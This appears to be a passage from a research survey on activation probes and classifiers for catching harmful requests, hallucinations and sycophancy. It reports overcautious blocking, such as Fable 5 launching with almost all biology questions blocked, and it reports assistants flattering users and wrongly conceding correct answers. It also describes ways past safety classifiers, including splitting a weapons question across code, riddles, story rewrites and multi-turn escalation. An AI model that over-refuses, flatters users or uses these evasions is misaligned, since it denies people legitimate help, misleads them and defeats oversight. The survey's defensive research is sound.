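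The training set had 4,046 prompts, with harmful ones from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions. The researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful requests and put harmful-looking text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. A request kept its "harmful" label whether or not the model refused it. The 3,850 unfamiliar prompts came from other collections, including one of innocent requests that sound toxic. These prompts also included jailbreaks and harmless tasks absent from training, such as repeating the text in capitals.

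All the probes read activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. Their performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The plain probe's AUROC was 1.0 on new prompts of the familiar kind and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones.

No single SAE feature could separate harmful from harmless prompts well, even in the training data. Probes that used about 20 features were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

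The team also trained a plain probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of the activation itself. This lowered the AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the information lost in reconstruction mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best features for telling the two groups apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the plain probe too. But SAEs may not have been necessary for this, since Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used simpler methods to find similar flaws in datasets, such as reading the texts that most strongly activate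 an ordinary probe.

### Why the features lost

One explanation Smith and colleagues considered is that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, since it depends partly on the judgement of whoever labelled the data. But then it is surprising that the plain probe generalised so well. Another is that the model has suitable concepts but the SAEs failed to learn them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to this. It tested four SAE designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

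Even a good SAE might not have helped, because accidental patterns, such as question marks, can also have features that are easy to interpret. Nothing in a sparse probe's training favors features for danger over features for punctuation.

In the discussion under the post, Sam Marks, who had worked on an earlier application of SAEs, disputed the conclusion. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false even if SAEs worked perfectly. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person inspect the features and exclude the irrelevant ones. Marks and colleagues had done this with a classifier trained on people's biographies, removing its reliance on gender without labelled data that isolated gender. Marks conceded that simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well in that case.

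Another reader argued that the comparison favored plain probes from the start. SAE features are roughly linear functions of the activation, so a probe on the features can do little that a plain probe can't, and it has less information to work with. What the model represents as harmful may also differ slightly from what the benchmark labels as harmful. If so, predicting whether the model will refuse would be a better test of SAEs than predicting a human label.

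One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the two approaches on many datasets and found that SAE probes rarely won. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. DeepMind later gave SAE research a lower priority, partly because of these findings.

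### Rare requests and false alarms

The plain probe has an AUROC of 0.999, but AUROC does not account for how common harmful requests are, and they are rare on a public service.

Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a probe detects 95% of harmful requests and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 100 harmful ones, and

harmful requests caught = 100 × 0.95 = 95

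false alarms = 999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

If the developer blocked everything the probe flagged, about eleven of every twelve blocked requests would be harmless. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more harmful requests through.

The usual solution is a cascade, in which the probe passes the requests it flags to a slower, more accurate classifier. If that classifier flags 95% of the harmful requests it receives and 1% of the harmless ones, the system flags about 90 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones in total. The classifier processes only 1,095 of the million requests, so it can use a lot of compute on each one.

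The classifier can't catch the five harmful requests that the probe missed, so developers set the probe's threshold low. Extra false alarms at this stage only use more computing time. The calculation also assumes that the classifier and the probe don't misjudge the same requests. Both might flag a harmless question about how a computer virus spreads.

### Long prompts and Gemini

Public AI services also receive inputs quite unlike a probe's training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes DeepMind's efforts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because people who defend computer systems ask very similar questions.

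Long prompts caused the worst failures. A probe scores every token and then combines these scores into one for the whole prompt, often by averaging. Suppose that ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 30 tokens, the average is (50 − 20)/30 = 1, and the probe flags the request. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is (50 − 990)/1,000 = −0.94, and the probe misses it. The DeepMind team's long prompts combined a request with whole code repositories and could be about a million tokens long.

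An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight in the average, but a small weight on each of a million irrelevant tokens can still drown out the request. The team therefore tried a design called MultiMax, which uses the highest-scoring token instead:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ)

Here yⱼ is the activation at token j after a small network has processed it, and each vₕ is a learned direction. A harmful passage now counts as much in a long prompt as in a short one. But a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that might score highly, and one version of MultiMax flagged 82% of long harmless prompts as harmful.

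The team chose a compromise for further tests. It takes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest of these averages. With equal weights, the harmful passage in the example would score 5 in a prompt of any length. A single stray token with a score of 5, averaged with nine scores of −1, would produce only −0.4.

The table compares several designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that judges a prompt by reading its text. All figures are percentages, and lower is better. The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

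| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1 | 0.5 | 47.6 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe | 87.9 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 3.5 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7 | 13.6 | 14.2 | 8.6 |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0 | 1.2 | 42.5 | 2.6 |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3 | 1.2 | 35.5 | 2.4 |
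| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1 | 0.7 | 20.7 | 2.0 |

Training on long prompts worked slightly better than the selected design, but it took 22 times as much compute. The team also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and independently found solutions similar to MultiMax.

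Even with better ways of combining scores, the probes still missed many disguised requests. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as part of a story, the selected probe missed 42.5% of them, about twice as many as Flash did. It also missed about twice as many as Flash when attacks began as innocent conversations and escalated over several turns. These results fit the earlier finding by Chua and colleagues that innocent-sounding rewording weakens a model's internal signal of harmfulness. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence.

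The main advantage of probes is their low cost. The model has already computed the activations, so running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as prompting a language model. In the team's cascade, the probe classifies requests that score near either end of its scale, and Flash classifies the rest. The cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap. Google has since used the findings to deploy probes in public versions of Gemini.

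### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic built a similar cascade to guard against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around it. An attacker could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in a piece of code and ask the model to put it together. They could also pose the question as a riddle, so that the reply seemed to be about "winter's breath" instead of hydrochloric acid. A classifier that reads the prompt and reply together is harder to fool in these ways, but it used 50% more compute than the earlier system.

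To reduce the computation needed, the team used a linear probe that reads activations from every layer as the model writes its reply. They estimate that for a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training the probe presented a difficulty, because each label applies to a whole exchange while the probe has to give a verdict at every token. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating them as harmless. The team first averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. They then weighted the training error at each position t by

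wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σₛ exp(zₛ)

where zₜ is the averaged score. If three positions have scores of −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give the opening a low score at almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same rule heavily penalises any position with a high score.

In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The decision then depends on both:

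final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month, starting in December 2025, in a trial called a shadow deployment. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal, or 500 per million. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, as in the earlier example, at least 400 of those 500 flags would be mistakes.

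The table compares the four systems Cunningham and colleagues tested. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
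| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Anthropic's headline figure of a 40-fold reduction in compute compares the final system with the one that used the most compute in the table. Compared with the earlier generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. False refusals also fell less than the headline suggests, because the earlier generation, as rebuilt for this comparison, had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, compared with the 0.38% Anthropic had originally reported. Replacing the small classifier with a probe raised refusals slightly, from 0.036% to 0.050%.

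People spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system, and none found a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight questions. They found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, which is too few to show that the probe made the system more robust, because one or two would be expected at the rate for the cascade without a probe. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for that cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

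Better evidence that the probe helps comes from a test on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts. A probe combined with a classifier stopped more of them than two classifiers combined did, although the team chose the weights for each combination on the same test data. The probe's scores also agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, which is useful because a cascade works best when its parts make different mistakes.

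### What companies use now

Anthropic used the same design when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. The model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) lists new classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its outputs, and frontier AI development. In September, the *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 described a probe that screens all traffic and escalates anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation, and on most interfaces a less capable Claude model answers flagged requests instead.

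OpenAI also uses detectors that read activations. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added them to GPT-5.6 to catch cyber abuse and built on those safeguards for GPT-6 Astra. It warns that the new model's safety checks may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

False alarms have been a serious problem in practice. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that a retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in Anthropic's tests. The company achieved this by rewriting the rules that define harmful content and producing new training data to match.

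Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model. Better detection may not help much with these, because the same request can serve a good or a bad purpose, and identical prompts produce identical activations whoever sends them. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

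### A detector without an explanation

Unlike most interpretability methods, these white-box probes work at commercial scale. To build one, a developer needs access to the activations and plenty of labelled examples, but does not need to know how the model recognises a harmful request. The technique predates current worries about AI safety. Barez and colleagues trace its popularity to studies of language from around 2015 to 2019, which tested whether properties such as sentence length could be extracted from a network's activations.

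Whether probes count as a success for interpretability therefore depends partly on how interpretability is defined. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes the company's probes as building on its interpretability research. Marks would not count a probe as interpretability if developers use it only to classify requests and never use the direction it finds. The progress described here mostly supports Marks's view, because it came from better training data and better ways of combining scores, one of which AlphaEvolve found by trial and error.

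The Gemini probes had access to activations, but Flash, which read only the text, had a slightly lower overall error and was misled by stories much less often. The advantages of probes were that they cost far less to run and, in Anthropic's system, made different mistakes from the other classifiers.

Marks thinks the case for understanding the mechanism is stronger when nobody can collect examples that isolate the problem. Experts can write thousands of harmful and harmless requests. It is much harder to find examples that distinguish a model that states its own beliefs from one that states what it thinks the user believes, because both models usually give the same answer. Another participant in the discussion doubted that developers would often lack suitable examples if they put as much effort into creating data as into interpretability.

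## How a model signals that it does not know an answer

What a model knows depends on its training, so people can't label the questions it is unable to answer once and use those labels to train detectors for many models, as they can with harmful requests. A model that doesn't know who directed an obscure film may say so, or it may name a director anyway, which is called a hallucination. The text of a hallucinated answer often gives no sign that it is made up, so a detector would have to use the model's behaviour or its activations.

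### Kinds of uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model may be uncertain whether to start with "Canberra" or "The capital", but this uncertainty about the next token doesn't indicate whether it knows the answer. If it divides its probability between "Canberra" and "Sydney", it is uncertain about the answer itself.

A model asked to name the first postmaster of a small village probably has no relevant fact stored. This may be visible because the model gives a different name on each attempt, but it may also repeat one plausible name. A model can also learn something false from its training data and state it as confidently as a fact. This kind of error is the hardest to detect, because the model may process the false claim just as it would a true one.

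A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration alone isn't enough to identify wrong answers. A model that gets 60% of questions right and reports 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. A second model that reports 90% confidence on half of the questions and 30% on the other half, and is right at those rates, is also calibrated. Its confidence is far more useful because it shows which answers are more likely to be wrong.

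The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), captures both qualities. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a way of splitting it that comes from weather forecasting:

Brier score = calibration error − sorting power + unpredictability of the task

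Lower scores are better. The first model scores 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and the second scores 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.15. AUROC, the measure used earlier for harmful-request probes, measures only the sorting. If the second model reported 99% and 95% instead of 90% and 30%, its AUROC would be the same, though the model would be badly overconfident.

### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal sign that a model recognises what a question is about. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest.

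They then used sparse autoencoders to read the activations at the last token of each name, and scored every feature:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that fires on 70% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.65. To find features for known names, the researchers reversed the subtraction. They wanted features that worked for all four types of name, so they ranked each feature by its worst score across the types. The highest-ranked features were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, one feature fired on altered titles such as "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", while another fired on the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

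These features also affect whether the model answers. The chat version of Gemma 2 2B sometimes declines to answer questions about names it doesn't know. When Ferrando and colleagues steered it with the unknown-name feature, it declined almost all of 100 such questions, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Editing the weights so that no component could write along that feature's direction made it decline much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but steering it with the known-name feature made it invent an answer. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

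The autoencoders were trained on the base model, before Google tuned it for chat, yet their features also influenced the chat model. Training a model to admit ignorance may therefore use a signal that the base model already has.

The features also seem to affect the later attention heads that extract facts from the position of a name. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attended less to unknown names, and that adding the unknown-name feature to a famous name reduced their attention to it. On this account, the feature reduces fact extraction when the model probably has no facts to extract.

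### Declining by default

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a fuller mechanism from studying Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which map how features combine to produce a particular token. *Circuit Tracing* describes how researchers build these graphs from a replacement model, in which more interpretable components approximate the MLPs they replace.

One example was Michael Batkin, a name Haiku doesn't associate with any sport. Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "Pickleball". This is a reasonable guess for a system that predicts text, since the next word is very likely to be a sport. When a user asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

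The graph for the apology contained two competing pathways. In one, features related to sport pushed the model toward naming a sport. The other, which was stronger, ran through a group of "can't answer" features. These receive input from features that fire on almost any chat prompt, and features for unfamiliar names made them more active. Haiku therefore seems to decline by default and to answer only when something switches that default off.

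When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "Basketball". To test this, the researchers turned up the "known answer" features in the prompt about Michael Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they turned the same features down in the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical".

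The same mechanism may explain why models invent things about famous people. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name activated some of the same known-entity features as Jordan's, though more weakly, and this was enough to switch off the default refusal even though the model could not name a paper he had written. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer.

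*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes hallucination in this account as a misfiring of the suppression. The account is persuasive for these prompts, but there are only a few, and some tests gave unexpected results. Turning up the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline to answer the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, which suggested to the researchers that they had found only part of the mechanism.

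### Strong steering and ordinary values

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, examined the problem of strength using the features that Ferrando and colleagues published for Gemma 2 2B. They first reproduced the steering result. On 400 questions about unknown names, steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

That kind of steering adds a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector, which pushes the feature far beyond its normal range. Che and Li therefore set the unknown-name feature at a single token to a value near the top of that range. The share of declined questions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they set the feature at the same token to the extreme value that steering reaches, the share rose by 12 points.

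Another test compared common and rare names for the same thing. For example, the model answered more accurately when a question used the full title of the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* instead of the abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name into the prompt with the rare one raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the value of the known-name feature lowered it by 0.2 points. The improvement therefore came from information in the activation at that token other than the feature's value.

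The test that gave these negative results can detect an effect. In the same study, setting the direction for refusing harmful requests to a natural value increased refusals by 29 points.

They also do not rule out an internal signal of familiarity. Che and Li computed ordinary difference-of-means directions for known and unknown names as well, and their effects differed between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying in the value from an unknown name reproduced 89% of the usual difference in how often the model declined, but copying in the value from a known name removed only 7% of it. In Gemma, the first change reproduced 27% of the difference and the second removed 61%. The direction is therefore nearly sufficient to make Llama decline, but Llama hardly depends on it at that token, perhaps because other components carry the same information or compensate for the change.

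No one has run the same test on the Anthropic circuit, which involves a different model and different features. But the evidence for that circuit comes partly from the same kind of unusually strong intervention.

### Signals that arrive late

A third group found a different sequence of events. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that have no answer. Some questions had no definitive answer at all, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and some needed a document that the researchers had removed. They measured each model's preference just before it wrote the first token:

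margin = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any declining token

A declining token begins a phrase such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". If the best answering token scores 12 and the best declining token scores 10, the margin is 2 and the model will probably answer. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or declined 97.6% of the time. Margins tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, but were still positive on 27% of them.

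Nguyen and colleagues split the margin into contributions from each attention head and MLP. They then trained scaling factors that strengthened or weakened these components, and found that about 5% of the components accounted for most of the effect in a typical model. Components that favoured answering were more common in earlier layers. Those that favoured declining mostly came later, and were often too weak to reverse the preference for answering that had already built up.

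Haiku declines by default, and recognition overrides that default. Here, the tendency to answer builds first, and a late correction is often too weak to prevent an answer. Both accounts could be right, because some unanswerable questions, such as "Who will win the election in 2060?", contain no unfamiliar name for a familiarity signal to detect.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a detector from their circuit, which lets us check whether locating the mechanism helped. They trained a small network on the contributions of the selected components to predict whether a question was answerable. Its average AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.78 for the margin alone and about 0.76 for a network trained on the same number of randomly chosen components. The detector also reduced the share of answerable questions that the models wrongly declined from 32% to 13%.

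Choosing the right components clearly beat choosing them at random. But HaMI, an existing detector that learns from whole activations and needs no circuit, averaged about 0.84, so most of the benefit did not depend on knowing which components make the decision. The circuit-based detector beat HaMI in 19 of 24 comparisons involving new datasets and larger models. It was not designed to catch wrong answers to answerable questions.

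### Asking the same question ten times

A much simpler approach is to ask the model the same question several times and see whether it gives the same answer. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this to measure uncertainty about an answer's meaning instead of its wording. They aimed to detect confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so the model might well give a different answer if asked again.

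The method samples several answers to a question, typically ten. A language model then compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

Suppose seven of the ten answers mean Paris and three mean Lyon. Then

H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) = 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 nats

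Entropy computed with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. For ten answers, it ranges from 0 if they all agree to ln 10, or about 2.30, if they all differ. A developer picks a threshold and treats answers with higher entropy as unreliable.

This black-box version needs only the text of the answers, so it works on models whose activations nobody outside the company can read. Its drawback is that it takes five to ten times as much computing per question. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reached the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, but the model must still answer each question several times.

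In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) replaced the repeated sampling with a linear probe that needs only one forward pass when the model is in use. They computed semantic entropy in the usual way for many training questions, labelled each question high or low, and trained the probe to predict the label from a single activation. Its AUROC was 0.7 to 0.95, depending on the model and the task, and only slightly lower when it used the activation at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

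One check suggests that the probe tracked the model's uncertainty and not just the type of question. When the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages attached.

An alternative to the semantic entropy probe is a correctness probe, trained on labels of which answers were right. On familiar tasks, the two probes detected wrong answers about equally well. On tasks left out of the training data, semantic entropy probes had the higher AUROC in every model tested, by 2 to 11 points. Kossen and colleagues suggest that this is because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on the world. A correctness probe might learn that the model is bad at geography, which wouldn't help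 it detect wrong answers on a medical exam. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either probe.

### Marking invented names as the model writes

Most of these experiments used short answers, but people often ask models for several paragraphs, and those answers mix true and false details. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect hallucinations by scoring each token as the model writes it. They focused on names, dates, citations and similar details because these have clear boundaries in the text and can be checked with a search engine.

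Several models wrote long, detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then picked out the specific details and marked each one as supported or not. The final training set had about 25,000 answers, including some to short trivia questions.

A linear probe read the activation at each token from a layer near the end of the model. Only part of a phrase may be wrong, such as the final digits in "born in 2002", so training gradually shifted toward scoring each phrase by its highest-scoring token. Also training LoRA adapters inside the model improved detection but could change the model's text.

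The table gives the AUROC of each method on Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity and token entropy both measure uncertainty about the next token.

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Short trivia answers | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
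| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' lead was largest on long answers. They also did well on medical questions and maths problems, neither of which was in their training data. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled answers and the other methods used none. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, token entropy slightly beat the linear probe on trivia, and semantic entropy slightly beat it on maths.

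The scores are also less impressive in practice. In long factual answers, the best probe caught 72% of the invented details when its threshold was set to flag 10% of the correct ones. If an answer contained 50 details, five of them invented, the probe would catch three or four of the inventions and wrongly flag four or five correct details, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model and make it say it didn't know. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold for stopping the model raised its accuracy on the questions it still answered, but any meaningful reduction in hallucinations also eliminated about half of the correct answers. They concluded the method was not reliable enough for production.

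Labelling errors may account for some of that. In a test on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

Probes trained on one model also detected invented details in text written by other models, with an AUROC usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of their score on their own model's text. They may detect how plausible a detail is given the knowledge stored in the model reading the text. They probably don't mainly detect uncertainty internal to the model that wrote it. Consistent with this, probes on larger models did better, and all the probes detected smaller models' errors more easily.

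### Where the detectors fail

A probe that scores almost perfectly on one task can fail on a closely related one. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to tell true from false on simple factual statements, then tested them on negated versions of the same statements. In some early layers, probes with a nearly perfect score on the original task had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated one, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones almost every time. Probes in the middle layers worked on both tasks. A developer who checked only the original task would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

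Probes work more widely when they are trained on more kinds of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of truth they were trained on, but transferred to only some other kinds. One probe, trained on a form of lying, scored about 0.28 on more ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. This is encouraging only if developers can anticipate which kinds will matter. Researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026, when *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cited earlier findings that hallucination detectors fail on unfamiliar data.

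Semantic entropy avoids this difficulty because it needs no training examples, but it cannot detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, just as it would be if the answer were right. More samples would not help. In the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of about 0.53 on unanswerable questions, little better than guessing. Models can evidently give consistent answers to questions that have no answer. Such questions were also outside the method's original purpose, since Farquhar and colleagues meant it to detect only arbitrary errors.

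Familiarity signals are most likely to let a made-up answer through when the subject is famous, as with Karpathy's paper, which is the opposite of what a cautious developer would want. Ferrando and colleagues looked separately at questions the model chose to answer, searching for features that differed between right and wrong answers. The best one in an early Gemma chat model had an AUROC of 0.73, which is better than chance but a weak basis for a warning. It also responded to phrases such as "remains under investigation" in ordinary text, so it seems to represent something being unknown in general.

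### Stated confidence and internal signals

Developers would not need to examine activations if models reported their confidence accurately. Several studies from 2026 compared models' stated confidence with their activations, and most found the activations more informative. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models were overconfident on factual questions, in one example giving a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer. A linear probe on the activation at the boundary of the answer, however, was well calibrated. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a similar result by Yuan and colleagues, in which written confidence held almost no information about whether an answer was right, but a linear model could predict correctness from the activations.

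A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of whether its answer is correct. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* cites work by Kumaran in which stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether a model would submit an answer than of whether the answer was right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* points out that the number may also depend on how the question is asked. Some small models have trouble producing a number at all. In a pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), the best prompt got a readable confidence score from one of the two models on only one question in five.

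A model's stated confidence has some basis in its computation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found evidence that models compute their confidence before anyone asks for it, store it in their activations and retrieve it later. It also found that this confidence reflects more than the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

A model's activations may contain less information about whether its answer will be correct than some other results suggest. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) examined Gemma 3 27B at the last token before it chose an answer. Linear probes explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in a separate, calibrated measure of confidence, but they predicted whether the answer would be correct with an AUROC of only 0.59. After controlling for both kinds of confidence, the study found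 that information about correctness did not help predict when the model would decline to answer. The model apparently declined when its confidence was low, with no further information about whether it was right. The timing may explain part of the difference from the more favourable results, since the probes had to predict correctness before the model had picked an answer.

If a model's activations hold a better estimate of its confidence than the one it reports, developers could train it to report that estimate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* proposes this instead of rescaling the number the model already gives. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) combines the estimate from activations with the reported one. It also describes a black-box method that uses reinforcement learning to reward accurate confidence, with accuracy measured by metrics such as the Brier score. For this method,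 developers need to know only which answers were right.

The sampling approach has the practical advantage of working with any model. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical systems, but does not describe a hospital that uses it. Token-level probes might be more useful as the first stage of a cascade, like the ones that companies use for harmful requests. A full fact-check can split one sentence into dozens of claims that each need several searches. A probe needs little compute and could pick out the few details most likely to be invented, so that only those are searched. A false alarm would then lead to an unnecessary search rather than the loss of a correct answer.

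## Finding and reducing sycophancy through internal features

A model may answer a question correctly when asked neutrally, but give a wrong answer when the user has just stated a false belief, so wrong answers don't always come from missing knowledge. Agreeing with a false claim is one form of sycophancy. Others include inflated praise and abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects.

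### Why a single answer is not enough

Suppose a user shows a model a poem and mentions that they love it, and the model calls it moving. The reply alone can't show whether the model is flattering the user, because an honest model could give the same reply. The standard test keeps the poem the same and changes only what the user says about it.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this kind on five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants commented more favourably on poems, arguments and maths solutions when the user claimed to like them or to have written them, and less favourably when the user claimed to dislike them. A user's tentative wrong guess also lowered accuracy on factual questions by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?",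 Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. These models are long out of date, but researchers still use the same tests.

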